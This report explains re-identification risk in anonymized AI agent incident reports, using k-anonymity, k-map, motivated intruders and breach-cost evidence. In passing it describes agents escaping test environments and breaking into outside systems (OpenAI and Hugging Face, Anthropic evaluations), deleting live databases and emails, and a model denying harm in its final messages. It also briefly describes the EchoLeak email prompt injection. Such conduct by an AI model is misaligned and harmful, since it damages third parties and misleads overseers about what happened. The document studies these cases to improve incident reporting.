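# Re-identification risk in anonymized reports of AI agent incidents and evaluations

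## Whose identity an agent incident report can hide

Re-identification means working out who an unnamed person or organization is, usually by comparing an anonymized text or dataset with other information. Researchers have studied it mainly in medical records, census tables and other data about people. The same problem arises in public reports about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code and databases. An agent incident is an event in which an agent's actions caused harm or came close to it, whether in ordinary use or in a test. Publishers often anonymize incident reports by replacing the name of at least one organization with its sector and rough size, such as "a large US health insurer". Several companies fit that description, but the rest of the report may fit only one of them, and some readers will know things that the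 writer did not consider.

The following report is invented, as are the insurer and the incident:

> Between 3 and 5 March, a claims agent at a US health insurer with over 5,000 employees wrongly denied 1,840 claims. The errors began after an update to one of the agent's tools. The agent ran on Model M.

"Model M" stands for the name of a commercial model, which a real report of this kind would include. The report omits the insurer's name but gives its sector, country, minimum size and AI supplier, along with the dates, an exact count and a cause.

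### The parties and their reasons

The insurer in the example is the deployer, the organization that runs an agent for its own purposes. A laboratory that runs an agent in a test is also a deployer. The insurer has reason to stay silent because patients may sue, regulators may open an inquiry, and competitors may mention the incident to its clients. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, drew on reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and expect that AI companies will also fear legal or competitive consequences if they report.

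The developer is the organization that built the underlying model. Naming the model in a report also identifies its developer, because who makes each model is public knowledge. Model M's developer could fairly object that the trouble began with a tool update at the insurer, and that few headlines will mention this.

Some incidents also involve an evaluator, an organization that builds or runs tests of a model, often for the developer. A badly configured test environment reflects poorly on the evaluator's competence, and it may lose its next contract as a result.

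An affected party is an outside person or organization that the agent's actions reached or harmed. In the example, these are the patients and the unpaid clinics. When a security test goes wrong, the affected party may be a company that has had no dealings with the developer. Naming the company tells attackers that its systems have a weakness, perhaps before anyone has fixed it. The company may not have heard of the incident by publication, in which case it cannot have agreed to what the report discloses.

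A report can also hide the identities of individual staff, such as the engineer who installed the update, the manager who approved it, or the colleague who reported it. Wei and Heim cite research showing that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason people don't file incident reports, and that this fear persists even in systems that don't collect the reporter's name. A job title is often enough to identify someone. An insurer is likely to have only one "head of claims automation", so anyone who identifies the company can identify that person too.

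One organization can hold several of these roles. *AI agent system deployers*, a page in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists OpenAI as developer, deployer and harmed party in one July 2026 event. A laboratory that tests its own model therefore cannot name the developer without also revealing the deployer.

### Where such reports appear

Much of the detail reaches the public through lab post-mortems, in which an organization explains how its own system failed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names the company, its evaluation partner Irregular and two of the three models involved. It describes the third model only as an internal research prototype and does not name the three organizations whose systems the models entered. The post invokes a "blameless postmortem culture", the engineering practice of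 looking for faulty processes rather than guilty people. This practice does not require anonymity, since Anthropic named its partner and took responsibility for the fixes itself.

Evaluation reports sometimes include transcripts, which record step by step an agent's reasoning, the commands it issued and the results. Transcripts are the richest evidence and the hardest to anonymize, because the names of machines, files and accounts can appear on any line. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the affected organizations. It was also discussing a review by METR, an independent evaluation organization, which would have access to all the transcripts.

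Incident databases rely on published sources. The AI Incident Database sorts the parties to each event into developers, deployers and those harmed, and its editors use a placeholder where a name is missing, such as "Unidentified companies compromised during Anthropic cybersecurity evaluations disclosed July 2026". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. The machine-written summary in its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) likewise refers only to "three organizations". Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* also draws on court and regulatory filings, and gives each event a permanent number and a sentence quoted from a source.

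These databases save a searcher the work of collecting reports, though they add no new information. The AI Incident Database attaches sixteen reports to each of the three Anthropic incidents. A permanent record that quotes a report verbatim can also preserve the original wording after the publisher corrects it. A name left out of one text may also appear in another. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* refers to "the same third-party partner" behind all the incidents in a later Anthropic review, but Anthropic had already named that partner in July.

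California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The incident reports it receives are exempt from public records requests, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack, a legal website. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, names the legislature as its recipient. Aggregation doesn't protect a company if its incident is the only one of its type that the office reviews in a year, because the total for that type then describes that incident alone.

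In academic case studies, researchers who study a company from the inside often give it an invented name and blur or change some details. Readers cannot tell which details are true, which protects the company but makes the study harder to rely on. If the same invented name appears in several papers, a reader can combine the details from all of them.

### Quasi-identifiers and anonymity sets

The vocabulary for judging such descriptions comes from research on data about people. In *k-anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) adopted Tore Dalenius's term "quasi-identifier" for a detail that identifies nobody by itself but narrows the candidates when combined with others. Her standard example is the combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Using 1990 census data, she estimated that these three details were probably enough to single out 87% of the US population.

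Sweeney also showed how someone can use birth date, sex and ZIP code to identify a person's records. A Massachusetts state agency had released medical data, without names, on about 135,000 state employees and their families. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars. Six voters on it had Governor William Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. She could then use the same three details to find his medical records in the agency's data. Matching records in this way is called linkage, and the outside records compared with a release, in this case the voter list, are called auxiliary information.

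The candidates who remain at any point form the anonymity set. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) defines it as the set of subjects within which a given subject is not identifiable. Subjects in this definition include legal persons, so it also covers companies. For an incident report, the anonymity set contains every organization that fits all the details given about the unnamed one. Counting companies by sector and size alone gives a misleadingly large set for the invented insurer, because many of those companies will not run a claims agent on Model M.

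Pfitzmann and Hansen add that the anonymity set depends on what the searcher knows, and that it normally only shrinks because searchers do not forget. They also note that a large set gives little protection to a likely suspect. If one insurer has advertised its claims agent at every trade fair, a searcher will still suspect it more than twenty quieter companies of the same size.

A writer can enlarge the set by generalization, which replaces a detail with a broader one ("the first quarter" for "3 to 5 March"), or by suppression, which leaves the detail out. To satisfy Sweeney's k-anonymity, the writer must do this until every record in the table shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. In the invented records below, the quasi-identifiers are sector, size and quarter, and k is 2.

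| Record | Sector | Employees | Quarter | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Health insurance | Over 5,000 | First | Denied valid claims |
| 2 | Health insurance | Over 5,000 | First | Sent letters to the wrong patients |
| 3 | Banking | 1,000–5,000 | First | Paid invoices twice |
| 4 | Banking | 1,000–5,000 | First | Paid invoices twice |
| 5 | Retail | Over 5,000 | Second | Deleted customer records |
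| 6 | Retail | Over 5,000 | Second | Issued false refunds |

Someone who knows only that a certain insurer is in the table has a one in two chance of picking its record. The banks have less protection. Their two records agree in the last column, so anyone who knows that a certain bank is in the table learns what happened there without having to choose between them. The retailers may have no protection. Sweeney assumed that no two records concern the same person, but one company can suffer two incidents in a quarter, and if records 5 and 6 both come from one retailer, they point to a single company even though k is 2. The last column could also help someone identify a company. Sweeney gave an example of two tables, each 2-anonymous, that someone could join through the column of medical complaints to single out individual patients. An unusual agent failure that has also been in the news could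 be used in the same way.

### A single story against the whole world

These counts are made within a dataset, but most incident reports describe a single incident. Such a report is a table with one row, so its k is 1 however vague the wording. "A company somewhere had a problem with an agent" would have the same k as the insurer's full address. The relevant count is the number of organizations in the world that fit the description. Sweeney called the corresponding form of protection k-map, which requires each released record to match at least k members of an outside population.

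In *k-map, the weird cousin of k-anonymity*, a post on a privacy researcher's blog, Ted compares the records of a 79-year-old in ZIP code 85535 and a 42-year-old in 60629. Each record may be unique in its dataset. But 85535, in Arizona, has about 20 inhabitants, and probably only one of them is 79, while 60629, in the Chicago area, has more than 100,000, of whom a thousand or more are 42. If the publisher shortens the Arizona code to its first two digits, the area includes Phoenix, and the first record could also belong to any of more than a thousand people.

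El Emam and Dankar (2008), in *Protecting Privacy Using k-Anonymity*, use the two counts to calculate the chance of a correct match. In what they call the prosecutor scenario, the searcher knows that the target is in the data. The chance is 1/*f*, where *f* is the number of records in the data that share the target's quasi-identifiers. In the journalist scenario, the searcher does not know who is in the data and will settle for identifying anyone. The chance is 1/*F*, where *F* is the number of people in the population who match the record's quasi-identifiers. In their worked example, a publisher makes a small dataset 2-anonymous and accepts a risk of one half. The smallest matching group in the population register has four members, so the searcher in the journalist scenario has only a one in four chance.

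For a single incident report, *f* is always 1, so the re-identification risk depends only on *F*. Both formulas treat the candidates as equally likely, which is wrong when there is a likely suspect.

Publishers of personal data seldom calculate *F*, because they lack the register. El Emam and Dankar cite costs of $150,000 to $188,000 to build one for a single profession in Canada. Ted calls the calculation "usually impossible" but makes an exception for datasets small enough that the owner can try to identify each record by hand. A single report about one large company is small enough, so its writer can count the candidates.

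### Who searches, and what they already know

In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells publishers to assume a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, libraries and public documents, and is willing to question people who may know more or advertise for anyone who does. The ICO's list of likely sources includes press archives and AI chatbots. This test is standard in British data protection practice and is meant to protect people, not companies, but it works just as well for an unnamed insurer.

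Journalists come closest to this figure. They have archives and contacts, and they can call every large insurer and note how each press office responds. The ICO does not count an educated guess as a disclosure of personal data, even when the guess is right. But a newspaper that prints a well-founded guess may damage an insurer as much as one that has proof.

Rivals already know the trade because they buy from the same suppliers, hire one another's staff and hear which companies use agents to handle claims. The name of the model may therefore help a rival identify the company more than the number of employees would.

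Litigants usually begin with a suspect, as in the prosecutor scenario. A lawyer whose client received an unexplained denial on 4 March already knows the insurer and wants to learn whether the report is about that company. If the case reaches court, a judge may order the company to hand over its records. The client can identify the insurer without those records, because she has only one health insurer and the date on her denial letter matches the report. The invented report describes up to 1,840 such patients, and their doctors' billing offices also have copies of the denials.

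Attackers want a system they can break into, and they can learn what to look for from a report that mentions a faulty tool. The ICO warns that intruders may turn to crime if the data is valuable enough. El Emam and Dankar similarly note that an intruder may obtain population registers illegally, which a lawful publisher will not do. A publisher who tries the same search using only lawful means will therefore tend to underestimate what an attacker can find.

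The insurer's claims staff will recognize the three days in March on first reading, and the engineers who took the support calls at the developer or the tool's supplier may too. For these readers, the anonymity set had one member before the report came out, and only their discretion or duty of confidentiality keeps them from passing the name on.

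## What others need to learn from a report

The insurer's claims staff learn little from a report on their own agent. It is more useful to another company that runs a similar agent and wants to avoid the same failure. The invented text would not help that company much, because it links the errors to a tool update but omits what kind of tool it was, what the update changed, and why nobody stopped the agent for three days. It includes the insurer's minimum size, but that doesn't help explain the failure.

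Wei and Heim distinguish two goals of incident reporting. Safety learning helps others avoid the same harm, while accountability holds someone responsible for it. Few reporting systems pursue both, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer information. The public usually needs a company's name to hold it to account, but other deployers need to know how the failure happened, which they can often learn without the name.

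### Causes and the records that reveal them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes back from the final mistake. The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

System factors are in place before the agent starts a task. They include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every task) and the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as a vague request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes by the agent, such as overlooking an input, misreading it, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one badly. Ezell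 and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behavior and do not assume that agents think as people do.

Suppose the insurer's tool looks up whether a policy covers a treatment. It returned "1" for a covered treatment before the update and "C" afterwards. The agent took "C" to mean "closed" and denied the claim. The change in the tool is a contextual factor, the lack of a format check in the scaffolding is a system factor, and the misreading is a cognitive error. Each has its own remedy. The tool's supplier can announce such changes, the insurer can add the check, and the developer can train the model to stop when it encounters an unfamiliar code. Readers of a report that mentions only a tool update would learn only about the first factor and its remedy.

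Ezell and colleagues also match each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. The system prompt, the scaffolding's logs and the developer's change logs reveal system factors. User prompts, outside material the agent read and details of its tools reveal contextual factors. To find cognitive errors, an investigator needs the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and the timestamps and identifiers that connect them. These records also help reveal system and contextual factors, although a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that led to its action.

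Their case study shows that readers may learn little from a report that names everyone involved. In 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The product and its developer were public knowledge, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request, or had recognized that they did not come from the user and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and a record of how Microsoft changed its defenses.

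### A field list from 23 experts

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked what a report should record when someone attacks an agent. Two editorial authors compared official definitions of AI systems and AI agents and drew on input from their 23 co-authors, who are experts in universities and companies. The experts contributed within their own specialties and did not have to endorse every part. The resulting list is preliminary, according to the paper, and is based on their judgment rather than a trial with real reports.

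The comparison turned up differences of degree that matter for reporting. The failure of a simpler AI system may come down to one input and one output. An agent's failure develops over many steps, can change other computer systems along the way, and may involve several models working together. The list therefore has 17 entries in three parts:

- **The agent and its path:** messages between agent and user, all reasoning text, the origin or version of outside data, everything the agent read or wrote, and its autonomy.
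- **Its capabilities:** the tools with their inputs and responses, actions on the operating system, the identity and login tokens the agent used, the limits of what it was meant to trust, and the chain of delegation back to whoever set the task.
- **Its components:** the other agents involved, the messages between them and the rules that coordinated them.

Several entries come in pairs, one for the design and one for the incident. "Theoretical autonomy" is what the design allowed the agent to do alone, and "effective autonomy" is what it did alone during the incident. The list also separates the tools available to the agent from the tools it used. If the insurer's design required a clerk to approve each denial, but the clerk approved them all without reading them, a report on the design alone would mislead other insurers about how much such a rule protects them.

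Pustozerova and colleagues also ask for a record of changes to memory, the information an agent stores for later use, because an attacker can plant a false entry there long before it does harm. They warn that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short to catch an attack built up in small steps. Memory can also fail without an attacker. In one incident, an assistant built with the OpenClaw software shortened its stored context, lost the user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and deleted more than 200 emails.

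### How much a missing detail matters

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which includes the OpenClaw case in its catalog, tested public reports by rebuilding the incidents offline. It describes 108 replications of 96 incidents, nearly all with a control version that lacked only the reported cause. One replicates a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In the incident version, the software's tests run on the live database, and in the control they run on a temporary one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

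Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications, sometimes only with older models or after changes to the setup. Eleven replications needed a product detail that the report had left out, and eight of them worked once it was added. In some, the missing detail was that the chat window loads images automatically, which can send data to an attacker without a click. Of the twelve that never worked, seven involved deletions or cloud systems, and their reports described the destructive command but little of the session before it. An account of the agent's actions should therefore begin well before the harmful step. The writer should take it from the logs rather than from the agent's final message, since Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in that message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

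An agent's prompts and other inputs matter as much as its actions. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI diagnostic tools the records of 220 failed agent runs. With complete records, one tool found the component at fault in 66% of cases and the decisive step in 30%. Without the inputs, these figures fell to 56% and 19%.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, replaced all the content in a set of artificial records with redaction marks, leaving only the order, type and status of each event. Five AI models still recognized most of the failures, but they located the origin in at most 0.5% of cases. When only the agent's faulty choice was hidden, they never located the origin. Hiding the tools' inputs and results did little harm, and four of the five models did as well or better without them. Every artificial failure began with the agent choosing a wrong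 reference, so tool results may matter more in other incidents. Still, readers of a fully blacked-out transcript can tell that the agent failed but not why, whereas a selective edit may preserve the explanation too.

Public reports are especially poor on tools and safeguards. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) could not establish the agent's tool access in any of the 487 public records of agent-related events described in *The Agent Incident Registry*, and in 390 the sources do not mention whether the safeguards worked. A general statement such as "the agent could use only approved tools" is not enough either, because it can be true both of a safeguard that works and of one that fails. Wang and colleagues rebuilt an incident in which a tool changed after the user had approved it, using two safeguards that both fit this statement. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the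 tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, checked at every use.

Readers often learn more from the task and environment than from the model's name. Differences in task and environment between the replications accounted for 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the five main models accounted for 2%. The model matters more when an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions of this kind, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of such sessions. The model's version also helps readers judge whether a problem is still current, because 23 of the replications worked only with older or weaker models.

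A deployer learns more from knowing which step went ahead without a person's approval than from a label such as "fully autonomous", which is a poor guide to danger. In the main group of records that Kumar and colleagues analyzed, 54% of those on fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those on assistants, but most of the assistant records come from researchers who demonstrated a flaw before it hurt anyone.

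Readers also need to know how the deployer found out. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If clinics had to alert the insurer to the wrongful denials, other insurers should check whether their own monitors count denials at all. The paper compares three reporting templates, of which the European Commission's includes the dates when an incident began, ended and was discovered. The gaps between these dates show how long the failure went unnoticed, which is useful to others even without the dates.

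All three templates ask about the type and severity of harm, and one also asks whether the harm can be remedied. Readers use the answers to decide how much prevention is justified. The report should connect the harm to its cause, because either is less useful alone. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they added warnings to the tool outputs that agents read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still caused harm in 58% of sessions when the warning gave only the hazard, but in 1 of 40 when it also gave the consequence. People may respond differently from agents, but a deployer can copy such a warning from a good report into its own agent's tools.

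### What to keep and what to publish

Investigators need far more information than other readers. Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report include the exact model and system version, basic facts about each tool and a redacted log. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs, the change history and the state of each tool, and give these to investigators on request. The proposal is meant for reports to authorities and databases, and was not designed to hide the deployer. In an anonymized report, even the shorter list of details may identify the deployer, since few organizations may run the same versions of the same tools.

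The expert list's 17 entries also describe evidence to collect, and nobody should publish all of it. For instance, login tokens could let a reader into the system. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might provoke an incident at a company to make it disclose confidential information, and they suggest using coarse categories in the public version.

The deployer has to preserve the evidence before deciding what to publish, because it can release withheld details later but can't recover deleted logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and offered some customers the option of having none stored.

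### Learning value and identifying power

*Where the Evidence Lives*, a 2026 study of exported agent records, measures both whether someone can pick out the customer a record concerns and how well the record supports a diagnosis. The table below rates each detail in an incident report on similar questions. The ratings are judgments about a typical case like the insurer's, and some examples add invented facts.

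| Detail | Example | Learning value | Narrows the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of actions, in general terms | Looked up cover, misread the code, denied the claim | High | Little |
| Kind of tool and its permissions | A coverage lookup; the agent could issue denials | High | Little |
| Exact tool chain | Every product with its version number | High | Greatly |
| Prompt at fault, paraphrased | Deny claims if cover is not confirmed | High | Little |
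| Role of memory | The agent treated its earlier denials as precedents | High | Little |
| Model and version | Model M | Medium | Somewhat |
| Degree of autonomy | Nobody reviewed the denials | High | Little |
| Safeguards and how they failed | The monitor counted crashes but not denials | High | Little |
| Means of detection | Clinics complained | Medium | Somewhat |
| Type and share of harm | 4% of claims wrongly denied | Medium | Little |
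| Exact count of harm | 1,840 claims | Low | Greatly |
| Duration | Three days | Medium | Little |
| Calendar dates | 3 to 5 March | Low | Greatly |
| Rare workflow | Checks claims against a registry for one rare disease | High | Greatly |
| Full transcript | Every prompt, command and result | High | Greatly |
| Sector | Health insurance | Varies | Somewhat |
| Number of employees | Over 5,000 | Low | Somewhat |
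| City | Location of the head office | Low | Greatly |

The table rates each detail on its own, so it is most useful for deciding what to remove first. The city, the dates and the exact count help a searcher a lot but are of almost no use to other deployers. Many companies could have a monitor that ignores denials, so the account of the safeguards is very useful to other deployers and barely helps a searcher.

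The hard choices are about how much of the exact tool chain, the rare workflow and the transcript to share. An error may arise only when one version of a claims database is used with one version of a document reader. A company using the same pair would want to know at once, but there may be only three such companies, and both suppliers have lists of their customers. In the rare-disease registry case, the few insurers that most need the full account are also the most likely to recognize who it is about.

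A transcript combines all these problems, which is why Anthropic withheld most of its own. An edited transcript may keep some of its value. *RedAct* (2026) describes a method, tested on 75 long tasks, for rewriting agent records so that competitors gain less reusable know-how while the evidence needed to check the agent's work remains. But the method protects trade knowledge, and an edited record that hides a company's methods could still identify the company.

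### When sector and size matter

A deployer reading about someone else's incident wants to know whether the same failure could happen to it. Knowing the sector sometimes helps. Denied health claims, for example, delay treatment and may break rules that apply only to insurers, so such an incident is more relevant to a health insurer than to a furniture shop. The sector is also hard to hide in such a case, because readers can infer it from the harm. Knowing the sector adds very little when a coding agent deletes a live database, because a bank and a school can make the same mistake if their tests run on live data.

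When a report mentions a company's size, the relevant fact is usually something more specific. A small company may have nobody to watch an agent at night, and a large one may have so many connected systems that the effects of one wrong command spread. "No one was on duty" explains the first failure better than "a company with 40 employees", and it fits companies of many sizes.

Sector and size matter more for counting. Sidhu and colleagues note that incident reports could show whether agents in certain fields cause harm unusually often. This requires a denominator, the number of agents or tasks the incidents came from. Suppose a regulator knows of twelve incidents at insurers and six at banks. If 300 insurers and 60 banks run such agents, and no company had more than one incident, the rates are 4% and 10%, so the problem is greater at banks despite the lower count. Kumar and colleagues lack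 denominators, so they decline to estimate failure rates from their 487 records. A regulator that has them can publish rates by sector without attaching a sector to each incident description, if each group is large enough.

Readers cannot judge how serious 1,840 wrongful denials are without knowing how many claims the agent handled, so a share such as 4% is more informative. But if the report gives both figures, anyone can work out that the insurer processed about 46,000 claims in three days and estimate its size from that, even if the report never mentions how many employees it has.

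## What exposure costs, and whether it stops organizations from reporting

If readers identified the invented insurer, it could face lawsuits, an inquiry and new attacks, and it could lose clients. Its share price could fall, and the model's developer could complain that the report broke a confidentiality clause in its contract with the insurer. Most of the evidence on how large these harms are comes from cyberattacks and data breaches, which companies have been reporting for much longer than agent incidents.

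### What a breach costs a named company

Lawsuits are the most predictable cost. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) notes that litigation follows almost every data breach, whether the company announced it or somebody else discovered it. The amounts vary widely. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) covers attacks in which outsiders took personal information from US companies. Slides on the same research (Kamiya and colleagues, 2020) list the known costs of 21 attacks, including $613 million in legal penalties and $536 million for investigation and repairs. The median for each was zero, so each total came from a minority of the companies.

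Regulators collected only about $2 million in penalties in these 21 cases. That total offers little reassurance to a company whose agent has caused harm, because public authorities can also demand changes to how the company operates, as California is now doing in its suit against OpenAI.

Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had lost customers' financial information in an attack with similar companies that had not been attacked, over the three years before and after. Annual sales growth at the affected companies fell by 3.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The estimate is only weakly significant, and large companies and retailers account for most of the decline. Shoppers can switch stores the same day, but many Americans get health insurance through an employer and cannot leave so easily, so a health insurer has more reason to worry about losing employers than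 individual members.

There is less evidence that publicity attracts further attacks. Of the 156 companies that Amir and colleagues studied, 58 suffered more than one attack between 2010 and 2015. But Kamiya and colleagues found that attackers tend to hit large, highly valued and well-known companies. Such companies would probably suffer repeated attacks even if nobody reported the first.

The contractual risk is still conjecture. A deployer may have promised its developer not to publish details of a model or a test, but it is unknown how often developers would enforce such a promise. Contracts can also require incident reporting. After Anthropic's July disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised companies to check whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that reach their systems.

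### Share prices after a breach

Economists estimate the damage to shareholders with an event study. They predict how a company's shares would have moved without the news, usually from the movement of the whole market, and subtract the prediction from what happened. The difference on day *t* is the abnormal return:

AR*ₜ* = R*ₜ* − (α + βM*ₜ*)

R*ₜ* is the return on the company's shares and M*ₜ* is the market's return. The constants α and β describe how the shares usually move with the market. If α is 0 and β is 1, and the shares fall 0.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is −1.5%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the total effect of the news.

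Kamiya and colleagues collected 307 attacks on 224 companies between 2005 and 2017, and analyzed the share-price response to 165 of them. The shares lost an average of 0.84% from the day before the announcement to the day after. The average loss was 1.09% when attackers had taken financial information, such as card or Social Security numbers. In the 47 attacks without such a theft, it was 0.23%, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

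Shareholders' losses from attacks are much larger than the known costs. Across 75 attacks, shareholders lost $104 billion in total, and Kamiya and colleagues attribute 99% of it to something other than known costs, mainly damage to reputation. That share is too high for two reasons. They included only attacks followed by a fall in the share price, so the total includes falls that happened by chance, with no chance rises to offset them. They also had no cost data for 54 of the 75 attacks and in effect counted those costs as zero. For the 21 attacks with cost data, 93% of the loss is still unexplained, although some of that may reflect lawsuits that investors expected and the data do not include.

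The invented insurer leaked nothing, so its case is closer to the 47 attacks without financial theft. But wrongful denials harm customers more directly than many leaks do, and investors might react more strongly to them. Breach studies cannot show whether investors would, and they do not apply at all to insurers without listed shares.

Kamiya and colleagues also found that other companies in the same industry lost an average of 0.37% over the same three days, even though investors knew which company the attackers had hit. A report on "a large US health insurer" could spread the damage further, because investors who cannot tell which insurer it describes have reason to doubt all of them.

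### Attacks that companies disclosed and attacks they hid

These averages describe attacks that became public, and companies have some control over which attacks become public. Amir and colleagues examined 276 incidents at listed US companies. In 143 of them, the company announced the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it when an outsider found out. The remaining 86 were mostly minor attacks that the company dismissed as immaterial or did not comment on.

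| | Company disclosed the attack | Company hid it and outsiders found it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Average change in share value after three days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Average change after one month | −0.72% | −3.56% |

Disclosing the attacks would not necessarily have saved the second group 2.8% of their value, because the hidden attacks were also more severe on an index that combines the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. Part of the fall may also be a penalty for concealment, as Amir and colleagues acknowledge. Outsiders may be more likely to notice a severe attack, which would make the hidden attacks in the sample worse than those that nobody found.

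Amir and colleagues explain the silence with a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985. Investors cannot see whether a quiet company is hiding an attack. They therefore value its shares slightly lower, by the probability *p* that it is hiding one multiplied by *h*, the average damage of a hidden attack. Managers compare this discount with the fall they expect after an announcement, so they announce mild attacks and hide severe ones. The largest loss they will announce, *x*, is the one that equals the discount:

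*x* = *p* × *h*

If the announced losses are spread evenly between zero and *x*, their average is half of *x*. The one-month average is 0.72%, so *x* would be 1.44%. Dividing that by 3.56%, the average for hidden attacks, gives a *p* of 40%. On this rough estimate, managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that the company is hiding one.

An anonymized report raises that suspicion about every company it fits. If it fits ten insurers equally well, investors can reasonably put the chance that any one of them is responsible at 10%. If it fits two, the chance is 50%, and by the estimate above the responsible insurer would do better to identify itself. The innocent insurer also has a reason to deny involvement, which would identify the responsible one.

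Fear of lawsuits may deter companies from reporting more than fear of the market's reaction does. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a research summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Amir, Levi and Livne write that companies usually justify their silence by calling an attack immaterial, but that the true reason is probably litigation. A company that discloses an attack can expect a lawsuit, which it avoids by staying silent unless somebody finds out.

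### How legal privilege keeps findings unwritten

Even a company that investigates an incident thoroughly may avoid writing a document that others could learn from. Under US law, attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, and work-product immunity does the same for material it prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Companies therefore often have a law firm hire the technical investigators, hoping these protections will cover the findings.

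*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because it would have to list all the mistakes. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is across the industry, but lawyers and investigators described the same habits.

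When lawyers do allow a report, they edit it. One asks for "no adjectives, no adverbs", and an investigator recalled arguing for days over whether he could call a server vulnerable. Many lawyers also keep recommendations out of writing, because if investigators list nine improvements and the client makes only three, a plaintiff can use the list after the next breach to argue that the client was negligent. The omitted recommendations are often what another company would most like to read.

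Lawyers are more willing to commission a report when the client had strong security, and several said they would avoid one when the findings were very bad. A database that relied on such reports would therefore overrepresent incidents at companies with strong security.

A company can also lose the privilege by showing its findings to an outsider. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers routinely refuse to give written findings to insurers, regulators and the police. Their earlier Lawfare article, *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response*, reports that some lawyers even keep the report from the client's own computer staff. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says that courts have continued to narrow the privilege and may treat wide circulation as a sign that a report served business purposes.

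Leaving the company's name off a published report probably does not avoid this risk, because the company has still shown its findings to outsiders. A plaintiff who identifies the company can argue that it gave up the privilege. Two US laws, from 2015 and 2022, let companies share certain information about cyber incidents with the government or approved organizations without losing the privilege. But these laws may not cover the insurer's report, because the insurer's agent misread a code and no attacker was involved.

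Privilege is also unlikely to protect an agent's logs. A court did not let the health insurer Premera Blue Cross withhold security audits from before a 2015 breach, because audits were a normal part of its business. The same reasoning would probably apply to routine agent logs and scheduled evaluations. A company could end up with logs that a plaintiff can obtain but no written analysis that its own engineers, or anyone else's, can learn from.

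### OpenAI and Google in 2026

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack in July, when its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

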